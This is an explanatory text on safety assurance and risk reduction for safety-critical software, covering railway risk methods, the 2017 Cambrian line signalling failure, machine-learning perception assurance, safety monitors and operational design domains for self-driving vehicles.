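Railways need better evidence about their software than the Army needed for Watchkeeper, because trains carry passengers and cross roads and footpaths, whereas the Army could fly Watchkeeper over empty sea. British railways have mostly relied on precedent, either following an accepted standard or showing that a new system resembles an old one. In 2017 a signalling system in Wales stopped sending temporary speed limits to trains. Its designers had justified the faulty part by comparing it with a French system that was still unfinished.

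### Handbooks and frameworks

Railway companies have the same duty under the 1974 Act as other employers, but their regulator is the Office of Rail and Road (ORR). For years engineers used a handbook called the Yellow Book to manage the safety of changes to the railway. The Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), which railway companies own jointly, published its fourth issue, *Engineering Safety Management (The Yellow Book) Fundamentals and Guidance*, in 2007 and withdrew it in January 2012.

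Gareth Topham, an engineer at the mining company Rio Tinto, describes the Yellow Book as pragmatic guidance on applying the European railway safety standards. An international handbook replaced it. Abbott Risk Consulting's *international Engineering Safety Management* (2022) is a recent issue of the handbook's volume on methods for projects. Railways traditionally base safety decisions on established practice and experienced judgement, with tests and trials where necessary. Topham warns that the past is a less useful guide when conditions are changing.

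RSSB's current framework, "Taking Safe Decisions", covers how companies monitor their operations, choose between possible changes and make them safely. It should also help them remove obsolete safety measures with confidence, according to Rail Technology Magazine's *How the rail industry takes safe decisions*. Removing a measure is harder than adding one. Gilmartin's *Is there a balance between safety and costs?* says a company will find it "extremely hard" to justify making safety worse to save money. ORR has found that most companies test whether a measure is reasonably practicable, but Gilmartin and Sobun's *Sound safety decisions for a high performing railway* reports that they do so inconsistently.

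### Three ways to accept a risk

For significant changes to the main line, companies must follow the common safety method, a procedure that Britain kept from European law. ORR's *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2024) explains that the company first decides whether a change that affects safety is significant, based on the worst credible result of a failure, how novel and complex the change is, and whether the company could monitor and reverse it. The company must also count other recent changes, so it can't avoid the procedure by splitting a large project into small ones. An independent assessor later examines the risk assessment but can't question the company's decision about significance.

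The company then lists the hazards and deals with each by one or more of three routes.

The first is to follow a code of practice, such as a European or British railway standard. The code must be widely accepted in the railway industry, or the company must justify it to the assessor. The company must also show that the code controls the particular hazard.

The second method is to compare the new system with a similar one, called a reference system. The reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use and must still qualify for approval today. The two systems must have similar functions, interfaces and operating conditions. If they differ, the company has to show that the new system is at least as safe or use another method to address the difference.

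The third is explicit risk estimation, in which the company estimates how often each hazardous event will happen and how much harm it will do, then looks for further measures until the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. The estimate may be qualitative. For electronic systems, the method also provides numerical targets. If a failure could lead directly to an accident with many deaths, the company need not reduce the risk further once it shows that the failure happens at most once in a billion operating hours. The limit is once in 10 million hours if the accident would affect very few people but kill at least one.

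If the company applies these routes correctly and puts the resulting controls in place, ORR won't normally ask for more evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Software projects have good reason to prefer a code of practice or a reference system to an explicit risk estimate. Testing can't demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. ORR also expects an explicit estimate to be robust, so that small changes in the assumptions don't produce very different requirements. An estimate of software risk that could be wrong by a factor of a thousand doesn't meet that condition. With a code of practice, engineers can show that they used the prescribed methods, and with a reference system they can point to years of safe service.

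Even years of service without a dangerous failure may not show that a signalling system meets its safety target. If 100 identical signalling computers run day and night for ten years without a dangerous failure, they accumulate 8.76 million hours. By the 3/*n* rule, that supports a claim of about one failure in 2.9 million hours, which is more than 300 times the target rate. ORR accepts that service history alone is unlikely to prove a high-integrity system safe. It also wants evidence that the reference system's developers used sound engineering methods, so comparison with a reference system also depends partly on a code of practice.

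### Automatic train protection

Railways can estimate some risks much better. Drivers occasionally pass a red signal by mistake, and decades of accident records show how often people die as a result. *The economics of railway safety* (Evans, 2013) attributes 61 of 224 fatal collisions and derailments in the European Union, Norway and Switzerland from 1990 to 2010 to such errors.

Automatic train protection (ATP) prevents most of these accidents by continuously monitoring a train's speed and braking if the driver goes too fast for the track or signals. The inquiry into the 1988 Clapham Junction crash recommended it, and British Rail tried it on two routes. The equipment worked but was expensive. In March 1995 the transport secretary told Parliament that accidents that ATP would prevent accounted for about 3% of railway deaths and injuries, excluding trespassers and suicides (Hansard (1995)).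 He decided against fitting it across the network and asked for cheaper alternatives.

The alternative to full Automatic Train Protection (ATP) was the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which brakes a train that passes a red signal or approaches one too fast. The Department of Transport told the BBC (1999) that full ATP would cost about £17 million per life saved, compared with £4.6 million to £6.5 million for TPWS. StrategicRISK puts the cost of ATP at about £14 million per life saved, when the railways were willing to spend about £2 million.

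Evans compared the costs and benefits of both systems over 20 years. The last row below applies HSE's rule of subtracting a measure's savings from its cost.

| | ATP, 1994 | TPWS, 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | £482 million | £550 million |
| Value of deaths and injuries prevented | £25 million | £59 million |
| Damage and disruption prevented | £32 million | £40 million |
| Total benefit divided by cost | 0.12 | 0.18 |
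| Net cost divided by value of deaths and injuries prevented | 18 | 8.6 |

With a disproportion factor of 10, the law would require TPWS but not ATP, and with a factor of 2 or 3 it would require neither. Nobody had fixed the factor, so even a fairly good estimate of the risk didn't settle what was reasonably practicable.

The gap between the two systems is also less certain than it looks. Evans discounted the ATP figures at 8% a year but didn't discount those for TPWS. Without discounting, steady benefits over 20 years would be worth about twice as much, and the ATP figure of 18 would fall to about 8 if the whole cost came at the start. But Evans thinks the ATP cost was too low, and using StrategicRISK's figure of £750 million would raise the 8 to about 13. These corrections are large, but smaller than the uncertainty about most software, and both systems still cost several times the value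 of the casualties they would prevent.

Two crashes put the 1995 decision under pressure. At Southall in 1997, an express passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing seven people. The express had ATP equipment, but nobody had switched it on, according to Railway Gazette. In August 1999 the government published regulations that required TPWS on all trains and at 30% to 40% of signals by 2004. Evans observes that the regulations avoided the question of whether TPWS was reasonably practicable.

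Two months later, 31 people died at Ladbroke Grove when a train passed a red signal and collided with another. According to London Review of Books' *Delays that kill*, TPWS would probably have prevented that crash but not the one at Southall, because it can't safely stop a train travelling above about 75 mph. Regulations requiring TPWS already existed before Ladbroke Grove, but the crash renewed demand for the more expensive system, ATP. Railway Gazette's *Law may impose ETCS in Britain* reports that in 2001 a joint inquiry wanted full ATP by 2008 on every route where trains exceed 160 km/h.

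In 2009 only 4.2% of British track had ATP, compared with 90% in Germany. But the railway had finished installing TPWS in 2003, and by early 2012 there had been no fatal accident of the kind that ATP prevents. Evans concludes from this record that the safety argument for full ATP had become even weaker, and that other benefits would have to provide most of the justification.

### The lost speed restrictions on the Cambrian line

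The Cambrian lines in Wales have used in-cab signalling since 2011, as a British trial of the European Rail Traffic Management System. A screen in the cab replaces trackside signals and shows drivers how far and how fast they may go, and the equipment enforces the limit. A computer called the radio block centre sends these instructions from the control centre at Machynlleth. Signallers enter temporary speed restrictions through a separate system called GEST, which passes them to the block centre.

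*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Rail Accident Investigation Branch, 2019) reports that just after 23:00 on 19 October 2017, a train requested permission to use a stretch of line that it had already released to another train. The block centre restarted itself, as it was designed to do in this kind of conflict. Such restarts happened 10 to 12 times a year.

The block centre kept permanent speed limits in memory that survived a restart, but it lost the temporary ones and relied on GEST to send them again. This time GEST didn't send them because one part of its program, the "Operation thread", had stopped, probably because it tried to read a corrupted database record. Two automatic checks monitored GEST's links to the block centre and to the signallers' terminal, but neither raised an alarm because both links still worked.

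Before trains could run again, the signallers had to compare the restrictions on their terminal with a printed list. But the same thread was supposed to update the terminal, and because it had stopped, the terminal kept showing the information from before the restart, with green flags indicating that every restriction was in force. The button for resuming service, which should have stayed locked, also became available. The signallers followed the procedure and resumed normal working at about 23:19.

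Trains started the next morning at 07:17. All seven missing speed restrictions were meant to give people at level crossings enough warning of a train. Drivers were supposed to know about them from weekly notices, but the first three drivers over the line didn't report anything wrong. At about 10:02 the fourth train travelled at 80 km/h through a 30 km/h restriction between Barmouth and Llanaber. Someone at a crossing there who could see 250 metres along the track would have had about 11 seconds to get clear instead of 30. Nobody was hurt, and the driver reported the fault.

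Technicians restarted the system several times without success. They then deleted the database and entered the restrictions by hand, on the advice of the supplier's support engineer. This restored the service but destroyed the evidence that could have confirmed the cause. The supplier, Ansaldo STS, had since become part of Hitachi, whose engineers built a replica of the system and deliberately stopped the Operation thread. This reproduced the failure, and no other fault they tried matched what had happened.

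### A check that was not independent

The European specification required the signalling to enforce speed limits to SIL 4, the highest safety integrity level, with no exception for temporary ones. Ansaldo had designed GEST only to SIL 2. Its engineers knew this and relied on the signallers' check to make up the difference.

SIL 2 allows a dangerous failure every 1 million to 10 million hours. To reach one every billion hours, the signallers could miss no more than one error in 100 at the better end of that band, or one in 1,000 at the worse end. That is a demanding standard for people comparing a screen with a sheet of paper late at night. The calculation also assumes that the screen is right whenever the upload is wrong. When one software thread controlled both, even the most careful signaller could not have caught the error.

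RAIB traced this mistake to the specification. Neither the system requirements nor the software requirements specified separate data paths for the display and the upload. Engineers in France wrote the software requirements, and the team in Spain that programmed from them probably never knew that the two functions had to be independent. The hazard log did require the terminal always to match the block centre, but the test for that requirement didn't check what would happen if part of the software stopped. Similarly, in HSE's older accident data, specifications caused more failures than programming.

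Earlier restarts provided little reassurance. Even 100 successful ones would support a claim of only about one failure in 33.

### What the comparison had hidden

European railway standards call for a "generic product safety case" for a component that several railways might use. This document sets out what the component can safely do and under what conditions. GEST didn't have one. Ansaldo argued instead that the Cambrian version was based on the version for a new French high-speed line, that the French version met SIL 2, and that the changes made for Wales preserved this level.

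Engineers who compare two systems naturally concentrate on the differences. At the time, both versions relied on the same thread and both block centres lost temporary restrictions in a restart, so even an accurate comparison could miss this weakness.

The French system was also unfinished. On the French line, the restrictions are entered by track maintenance staff, who work in a different place from the signallers. After each restart, they would have had to check the restrictions and unlock the system at the signallers' request. To avoid this, the designers moved the restrictions into permanent memory, which also removed the danger, though they had not noticed it. The Welsh system kept the old design, so it no longer resembled the system that was supposed to justify it.

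The independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, came close to finding the problem. It raised an objection of the most serious kind because it had seen no full independent assessment of the French version. Ansaldo replied that the French railway, SNCF, hadn't asked for a product safety case, and supplied SNCF's review of the wider system. The assessor accepted this and closed the objection, which gave the review panel at Network Rail, the line's owner, less reason to investigate. Network Rail had countersigned the GEST safety report, but RAIB thinks it probably lacked the experience to examine the detailed requirements rigorously.

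ORR's current conditions for a reference system would have excluded the French version because it had not yet been proven in service. But if the French line had opened with the original design and run for a few years without a corrupted record, the comparison could have passed. The conditions are better at excluding an unfinished reference system than at catching a flaw that both systems share.

According to RAIB, a rigorous product safety case would probably have exposed the fault. Hitachi believes nobody could have written one, because GEST ran on commercial hardware and software. RAIB may be slightly optimistic, since the team that overlooked the shared thread in its hazard analysis could have overlooked it again in a safety case. Stopping each part of the program in turn and watching the display would have been a more direct check. Hitachi's engineers did this after the incident, just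 as investigators reproduced the first Watchkeeper crash on a rig.

The French change also matters under ALARP because it showed that permanent memory was practicable, and Ansaldo could have fitted it in Wales even after the line opened. The company considered this unnecessary because the signallers already checked the display. An operator that rejects a safety measure because it considers an existing safeguard good enough needs evidence that the safeguard will work when the equipment fails.

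After the incident, Network Rail first required staff to enter every restriction by hand after a restart and send a test train over the line. It later replaced this with a second restart and an independent check of the data log. Stewart (2024), in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, reports that RAIB recommended that Hitachi provide a technical solution that met SIL 4, and that ORR closed that recommendation in March 2024.

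### Software standards and machine learning

The standard for the Cambrian software was EN 50128, which, like IEC 61508, relies on a controlled development process. Developers turn the customer's needs into system requirements, then software requirements, a design and finally code, and check each stage against the one before. They then test the software, starting with small modules and working up to the whole system. On the Cambrian project, the need for a separate data path never entered the written requirements, so tests based on those requirements could not check whether the finished program had one.

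In 2023 CENELEC, the European body for electrical standards, replaced EN 50128 and a separate standard for software on board trains with EN 50716. Even with a better standard for developers, the buyer still has to do its part in setting the requirements. RAIB recommended that Network Rail adopt a mandatory procedure for buying high-integrity software, including rules for reusing a system that another railway has accepted. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Stewart, 2023) records that ORR closed this recommendation in March 2023. Simon French, then RAIB's chief inspector, described digital systems as collections of "black boxes", often bought ready-made or imported from another application, whose interactions are hard to predict.

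Machine learning makes the common safety method harder to apply. ORR treats novelty and complexity as reasons to call a change significant under the method, so a learned component that affects safety would probably need the full procedure and an independent assessor. A code of practice for conventional software would be less help, for the same reasons that IEC 61508 is hard to apply to neural networks. A reference system would also be less help if the new line exposed the neural network to different weather, lighting and vegetation.

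Conventional automatic train protection (ATP) could guard against some mistakes by a camera system that advises the driver. If the system gave wrong advice about speed, ATP could still enforce the limit, but it couldn't protect a person on the track whom the camera failed to detect.

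## Machine-learning components in vehicles, drones and vessels

A car, drone or ship that steers itself has to recognise what is in front of it. Engineers usually use machine learning for this because nobody can write rules that describe a pedestrian in every posture, coat and kind of light. They collect thousands of labelled images and adjust a neural network until it labels most of them correctly.

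Requirements are difficult to trace, as Def Stan 00-56 acknowledges, because what the network has learned is spread over millions of numbers. The training images act as part of the specification, so if none of them shows snow, the detector in effect has no requirement covering snow. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), which the nuclear regulator commissioned from the consultancy Adelard, leaves open how to check such a specification. Small changes in an image can also change the result, so a detector may pass every test and still fail on inputs between the test cases. Researchers have designed a T-shirt that stops a common detector, YOLOv2, from recognising the person wearing it.

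### One detector, from requirement to road

The University of York developed a method for assuring machine-learning components called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems). Developers start from the hazards of the whole machine, set safety requirements for the component, manage the data, then train, verify and deploy the model. At each stage they collect evidence for a safety case. Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025), in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, consider AMLAS not yet suited to the highest safety integrity levels.

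In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (2025), Richard Hawkins of York took a stop-sign detector for a self-driving car through much the same sequence to illustrate ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's document on AI safety. A team could treat a pedestrian detector in the same way.

The vehicle's engineers first decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable. The camera captures each sign in many frames, so they turn this limit into requirements for single frames. The detector must find a sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames. Needless braking can cause a rear-end collision, so the detector must also correctly report that there is no sign in more than 99% of frames without one. It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

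These figures are safe only if the errors are scattered across frames. At 30 frames a second, a 1% rate of false detections would produce one about every three seconds, so the software that controls the car has to wait for the same result in several frames. This check also means that scattered misses do little harm. But a detector that misses the same one sign in 20 in every frame, and always detects the others, also meets the 95% requirement. If a car with this detector passes 100 stop signs in 1,000 miles, it will miss five completely.

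ONR's study found hints of this pattern in a public benchmark for tracking pedestrians. One of the better systems missed 24% of the individual appearances of people and lost track of 22% of the people for most of their time in view. If the misses had been random, it would have lost hardly anyone for that long. A limit on the share of signs missed in most frames would guard against this pattern better than a limit on missed frames.

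Next, the developers need a score they can measure on a set of images. Hawkins uses mean average precision, which combines how many signs the model finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well its boxes overlap the true ones. The model must score at least 0.90. The developers have to show that this is high enough to satisfy all the vehicle's requirements. That isn't obvious, because a gain in one part of the score can hide a loss in another.

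The model must also reach 0.90 in all the listed conditions, which are four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. These make 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, and Hawkins wants data for every one that can occur. The example uses about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign, or roughly 1,200 per class. Even if the images were spread evenly, there would be fewer than one image for each combination in each class.

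The developers therefore create synthetic images to fill some of the gaps, such as heavy rain, and check a random sample of them. The original photographs come from German roads. The developers remove signs that don't apply in Britain, but that doesn't add the British signs that Germany doesn't use.

The developers start training from a network built for a self-driving truck, which saves time and computing. They train many candidate models, discard those that fall short of the targets on images held back from training, and choose among the rest by weighing missed signs against false detections. They record the reasons for each choice in a log.

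Other people then prepare the verification images, including cases that human drivers find hard, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. The chosen model's score stays at 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 on the test's scale. The detector is meant to do no worse in fog than a competent driver, so somebody still has to work out what fog on a real road corresponds to a haze level of 0.5.

Hawkins's example ends at verification. For deployment, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to consider how the car's computer differs from the one used for development, and to validate the detector in the complete vehicle. According to ONR's study, they must repeat most of the tests if they later change the model or its training data. Engineers at Sizewell B faced the same problem, because each correction to a program produced a new program to test.

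### Whether more data or another sensor is worth the cost

Reasonable practicability matters throughout this process, but most of all when verification exposes a weakness. Suppose a fleet of 10,000 cars will run for ten years, and missed signs in thick fog would cause 0.02 deaths a year across the fleet, or 0.2 in total. If a life is valued at £2 million and the disproportion factor is 10, the manufacturer must spend up to £4 million to remove the whole risk.

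Collecting and labelling foggy images would cost £400,000, so the manufacturer must do it if it would remove at least 10% of the risk. More precise positioning equipment, which would let each car look up stop signs on a map, would cost £300 a car, or £3 million in total, so it is required only if it would remove at least 75% of the risk. If the images halve the risk, the manufacturer need spend no more than £2 million on reducing the rest, so the positioning equipment is no longer required, however well it works.

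The costs are easy to quote, but the manufacturer can't know what share of the misses the new images will prevent until the developers retrain the model. Retraining might also make the model worse in other conditions. For about £40,000, the developers could first buy a tenth of the images and measure the effect. Hawkins mentions the cheaper option of letting the car drive itself only up to a certain level of fog.

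### Estimating a failure probability

These calculations assume that somebody knows the risk. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, tried to derive part of it, the probability that an image classifier makes a mistake. The group included Xingyu Zhao of the University of Liverpool and two researchers from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). They divide all possible inputs into small cells and combine two estimates for each cell:

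λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ

Here λ is the probability that the model misclassifies the next input, Opᵢ is the probability that this input falls in cell *i*, and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the model gets wrong. Estimates of Opᵢ come from data about how people will use the system, and estimates of λᵢ come from robustness tests on many slightly altered versions of an input.

Suppose the input images are divided into only two very large cells, clear and foggy. Clear images make up 99% of the total, and the model fails on one in 1,000 of them. The other 1% are foggy, and it fails on one in 10 of those. The overall failure probability is 0.00099 + 0.001 = 0.00199, or about one in 500. If the share of foggy images doubles, that probability rises by about half, even though the model has not changed.

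Dong and colleagues tried the method on artificial data, where each input was a point in a square. They used 62,500 cells and estimated a failure probability of 0.0049. The model's error rate on ordinary test data was nearly four times as high, at 0.018. They attribute the gap to the model's robustness, but the way they label cells may also contribute. If a cell contains no data, they treat the model's most common answer there as correct. A cell that the model gets entirely wrong then counts as entirely right, which makes the method most optimistic where there is no data.

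The published margin of error also looks too small. The upper bound at 97.5% confidence is given as 0.0049, almost the same as the estimate. With the published variance of 0.000004, the paper's formula would give about 0.0088. The 0.0049 figure is right only if 0.000004 is actually a standard deviation.

The method depends on seven assumptions:

- Inputs with different correct labels are a minimum distance apart, and the data reveal that distance.
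- The data represent real use.
- Every input in a cell has the same correct label.
- The model does better than random guessing in every cell.
- Inputs are spread evenly within each cell.
- The estimates for different cells are independent.
- For images, where the team can test only a sample of regions, this sampling is the main source of uncertainty.

Dong and colleagues accept that several of these assumptions may not hold. Developers often balance their training data on purpose, as Hawkins does, so the data don't represent real use. Dong's team suggests reweighting such data or updating the estimate during operation. They also admit that independence is hard to justify.

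Images cause a further problem because they have too many possible cells. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 numbers. A simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and other equipment had to recognise six kinds of object. The team compressed each image to eight numbers, estimated the pattern of use from those, and tested a random sample of regions. A fault tree, a diagram of how failures combine, showed how a misclassification could lead the vehicle to plan a bad route and come too close to the equipment.

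Training on deliberately disturbed images lowered the underwater vehicle's estimated failure probability. But on a real wheeled robot that read traffic signs, the same kind of training cut the model's precision score from 0.98 to about 0.81. The team warned that it could make the robot less reliable. An ALARP argument therefore can't assume that a recognised robustness technique reduces risk. The team also had no firm target for the underwater vehicle. It proposed matching human divers and remote operators, but noted a lack of data on how often they have accidents.

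ONR's study also describes conservative Bayesian inference, which doesn't require a map of every input. Engineers state a limited prior belief, and the method uses the least favourable distribution that fits it. Suppose they are 90% confident before testing that a detector fails on at most one in 10,000 demands. After 1,000 tests without a failure, they can be about 96% confident that it fails on no more than one in 1,000. From tests alone, they would need 3,000 without a failure to be 95% confident of that. The initial 90% confidence has to come from other evidence, which Dong and colleagues hoped their estimates could supply.

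### The cost of a wrong answer

A failure probability is only part of the ALARP comparison, because some mistakes matter much more than others. Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, include these consequences directly. Three of them list HSE as an affiliation. They define a model's risk as its expected cost:

*R* = Σ P(*s*) × P(*o* | *s*) × *I*(*s*, *o*)

The sum covers every true situation *s* and every model output *o*. *I* is the harm from acting on that output in that situation, so a model creates no risk if nobody acts on its output.

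Their example is a neural network that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. They compare it with an inspector, who costs £350 an image and never makes a mistake, and with a hybrid. In the hybrid, the model checks every image and the inspector checks only the welds it flags for cracking or lack of penetration (weld metal that doesn't extend through the joint).

| True state of the weld | Inspector | Model alone | Hybrid |
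|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity (gas bubbles) | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The figures are expected costs per image, including repairs and later failures. In tests on 246 images, the model passed 2 of 64 cracked welds as sound. After allowing for the small sample, the estimated chance of missing a crack is 3 in 68, or about 4.4%. A missed crack costs about £49,000 on average, so missed cracks account for about £2,150 of the £3,156 expected cost.

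The model missed none of the 60 welds with lack of penetration. The method still allows for a 1 in 64 chance of a miss, which adds about £1,520 to the expected cost of each such weld. More testing could show that the true chance is smaller. Perfect knowledge of the model's reliability would be worth up to £5,107 for 100 images of such welds. That knowledge would be worth nothing for sound welds, because no result would change the choice of method.

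Assuming the three defects are equally common, the hybrid costs less than the inspector when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound. Di Francesco and colleagues regard a model's risk as ALARP once further verification would cost more than it is worth. That is an ordinary cost-benefit rule, whereas British law requires the cost to be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The inspector is an existing safeguard, so a company should have to show gross disproportion before removing it. If the failure costs represent harm to people and are given ten times the weight, the hybrid is justified only when more than about 98% of welds are sound.

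The assumption of a perfect inspector, by contrast, favours the inspector over the model. Di Francesco and colleagues call it unrealistic but chose it as the hardest benchmark for the model. An inspector who missed as many cracks as the model would lose most of that advantage on cracked welds.

The approach suits welds because a few hundred images are enough to measure error rates of a few per cent, and a company can estimate what its repairs and leaks cost. A carmaker would struggle to list every situation on the road, let alone give each a probability, but the method would still help it decide which tests to pay for. As in ACARP, the value of evidence depends on the decisions it could change.

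### How much a monitor can carry

Developers may first have to justify using machine learning. According to ONR's study, a nuclear safety case will very likely have to show that the learned component is necessary and explain why simpler technology couldn't do the same job. If the component is necessary, the study recommends limiting how much safety depends on it. A simpler, conventional monitor can move the system to a safe state when it detects signs of a problem.

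Adding an independent safeguard greatly reduces what the developers have to prove about a learned detector. Suppose a driverless truck in a port must hit a person in no more than one of 100,000 encounters. If safety depends entirely on the detector, the developers need about 300,000 realistic encounters without a failure. If they add a laser scanner that stops the truck when anything comes too close, and the scanner fails one time in 1,000 and independently of the detector, then the detector may fail one time in 100. About 300 realistic encounters without a failure can support that rate.

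As at Sizewell B, a shared cause of failure can invalidate the calculation. If heavy rain accounts for 1% of the detector's failures and also blinds the scanner, the truck will hit someone in about one in 9,000 encounters, 11 times the limit. Voting among several learned sensors has the same weakness. In ONR's study, five independent sensors that are each right 90% of the time are right 99.1% of the time by majority vote, but all five could fail on objects missing from all their training data.

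A monitor also needs its own way to detect the hazard. A laser scanner can detect an obstacle without identifying it, but it can't tell whether a junction has a stop sign. A map might show the sign, but not if the sign was added after the map was made. There must also be a safe state for the monitor to trigger. The truck can stop, but a drone can't stop its engine in mid-air, and a ship that stops may drift into danger.

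Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for Dstl that cover learned sensors and monitors. As Dong and colleagues describe the templates, developers must argue that the safety requirements are well defined, complete and valid under an accepted test of risk, such as ALARP. The rest of the case shows that the system meets those requirements. This order is sensible, but developers set the requirements before they know what the trained model can do. They need to reconsider whether the risk is ALARP after verification, when they can see which improvements are possible and what they cost.

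The templates also require developers to record "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim. For example, one defeater for the claim that the stop-sign detector works in moderate fog is that synthetic haze may not resemble real fog. This would weaken the evidence without proving the claim false. A road trial in which the detector missed signs in light fog would contradict the claim itself. Developers should challenge a monitor in the same way, such as by asking whether its sensors fail in the same weather as the detector's.

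The maritime proposal by Barker and colleagues relies on architecture even more explicitly. They consider a hypothetical ship that uses a neural network and cameras to avoid collisions, and place this system in class II, the middle class of ISO/IEC TR 5469, partly because radar backs up the cameras and the network doesn't learn at sea. They advise against using class III technology, for which no adequate methods exist, by itself in a safety function. Engineers can make such technology easier to assure by restricting where it operates, having a conventional system check its decisions, or providing a fallback, and may not have to change the network itself.

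For obstacle avoidance, the safety argument can reasonably rest mainly on the architecture, provided that a simple sensor can detect the danger and the machine has somewhere safe to go. Developers still have to measure the learned component's performance, but only to a level that testing can reach. The argument is much weaker for tasks such as reading signs, where the learned component may be the only part that can recognise the hazard.

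Barker and colleagues propose introducing autonomy in stages. A ship would start with close human control and narrow operating limits, and its operators would relax both as evidence accumulated. But performance in calm, open water is weak evidence of how the ship will perform in a crowded harbour in fog, so each relaxation needs tests in the new conditions before the crew hands over control.

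## Restricting where self-driving cars and drones may operate

An operator who doesn't know how often a machine will fail can still choose where it runs, as the Army did when it flew Watchkeeper over the sea. Engineers call the conditions in which a self-driving car may operate its operational design domain (ODD). *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) defines the ODD as the operating conditions that a driving system, or one of its features, is specifically designed to handle, and describes limiting it as the most common approach for highly automated cars already on the road.

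### Why a restriction helps when the failure rate is unknown

Suppose a driverless shuttle could run either throughout a town at 40 mph or around a loop in a business park at 10 mph. On the loop it meets a tenth as many people per mile, and anyone it hits is a twentieth as likely to die. If the shuttle mishandles the same share of encounters in both places, choosing the loop cuts the risk of death per mile by a factor of 10 × 20 = 200. The factor is the same whether the shuttle mishandles one encounter in 100 or one in a million.

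Testing also provides better evidence when the domain is small. A few thousand laps of the loop would include most of what the shuttle will encounter there, while the same number of trips through the town might never include a flooded road or a police officer directing traffic.

Restricting where a system operates partly makes up for not knowing its failure rate in the ALARP comparison. In the worked example of a machine controlled by software, the engineers knew only that the risk lay between 0.00001 and 0.01 deaths a year, so they couldn't tell whether the law required a £300,000 safety measure. If a restriction cuts the risk by a factor of 200, the top of the range falls to 0.00005. A measure that removes 90% of that risk for 20 years prevents 0.0009 deaths, worth £1,800 at £2 million a life, and a disproportion factor of 10 raises the spending limit to £18,000. The operator can now reject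 the £300,000 measure without knowing the failure rate, because even the highest risk in the range doesn't justify it.

All of this depends on the machine staying within its limits.

### Keeping a machine within its limits

Restricting where a self-driving car or drone may operate involves several steps, each of which can fail. Engineers first specify the conditions under which it may operate. The machine must then detect when it is leaving these conditions and fall back to a safe state. The operator widens the conditions as evidence accumulates.

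Some limits are easy to specify, such as a list of streets or a top speed. Weather is harder, because a computer can't apply a limit of "light rain" until somebody turns it into a measurement. Zhang and colleagues also include the behaviour of other road users in the ODD. A car should be able to cope with a driver who cuts in, but engineers have to decide how severe a cut-in it must handle. Zhang and colleagues know of no method that defines an ODD completely, so after an accident it may be unclear whether the car performed badly inside its ODD or had left it. Engineers need to improve the car if it was inside its ODD, and keep it away from those conditions if it wasn't.

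A car can check its position against a map, but it has to recognise fog with sensors that fog may impair. Suppose a taxi runs into thick fog on one trip in 1,000 and recognises it 95% of the time. One trip in 20,000 then continues in conditions for which nobody has tested the car. A fleet that gives 100,000 rides a week would make five such trips.

When a car does recognise the fog, it still has to drive to a safe place and stop. Engineers therefore need to set the limit so that the car starts to pull over while it can still drive safely. A car that needs 60 metres of visibility might begin to pull over when visibility falls below 100 metres. Stopping is also much safer on a quiet street than in the middle lane of a motorway, so a fallback that works in one domain may be dangerous in a wider one.

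Widening the limits on where a system may operate is difficult because most of the evidence comes from inside the existing limits. Self-driving cars offer the best test of how much that evidence can show about operating outside them, because they have driven so many miles.

### How many miles would be enough

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, of the American research institute RAND, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Their benchmark was human drivers' record in 2013, which included 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, a fleet would need to drive about 3 / 0.0000000109 = 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher.

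That assumes perfect performance. If some crashes are fatal, the developers have to estimate a rate. To estimate it to within 20%, they need to observe (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles. To show that the cars are safer than people, they need

*n* = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (*H* − λ))²

miles, where *H* is the human rate and λ the cars' true rate. The number 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and 0.842 gives the developers an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. If the cars are 20% safer, the answer is about 11 billion miles.

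| What the developers want to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Cars 20% safer than human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

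A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, they would need 215 billion miles to show it. The death rate for human drivers also changes in the meantime. It fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an engineer on a system-safety mailing list accepted the arithmetic but questioned the assumed fleet size. The engineer calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. That is correct, but a developer could accumulate those miles only by putting 100,000 unproven cars on public roads.

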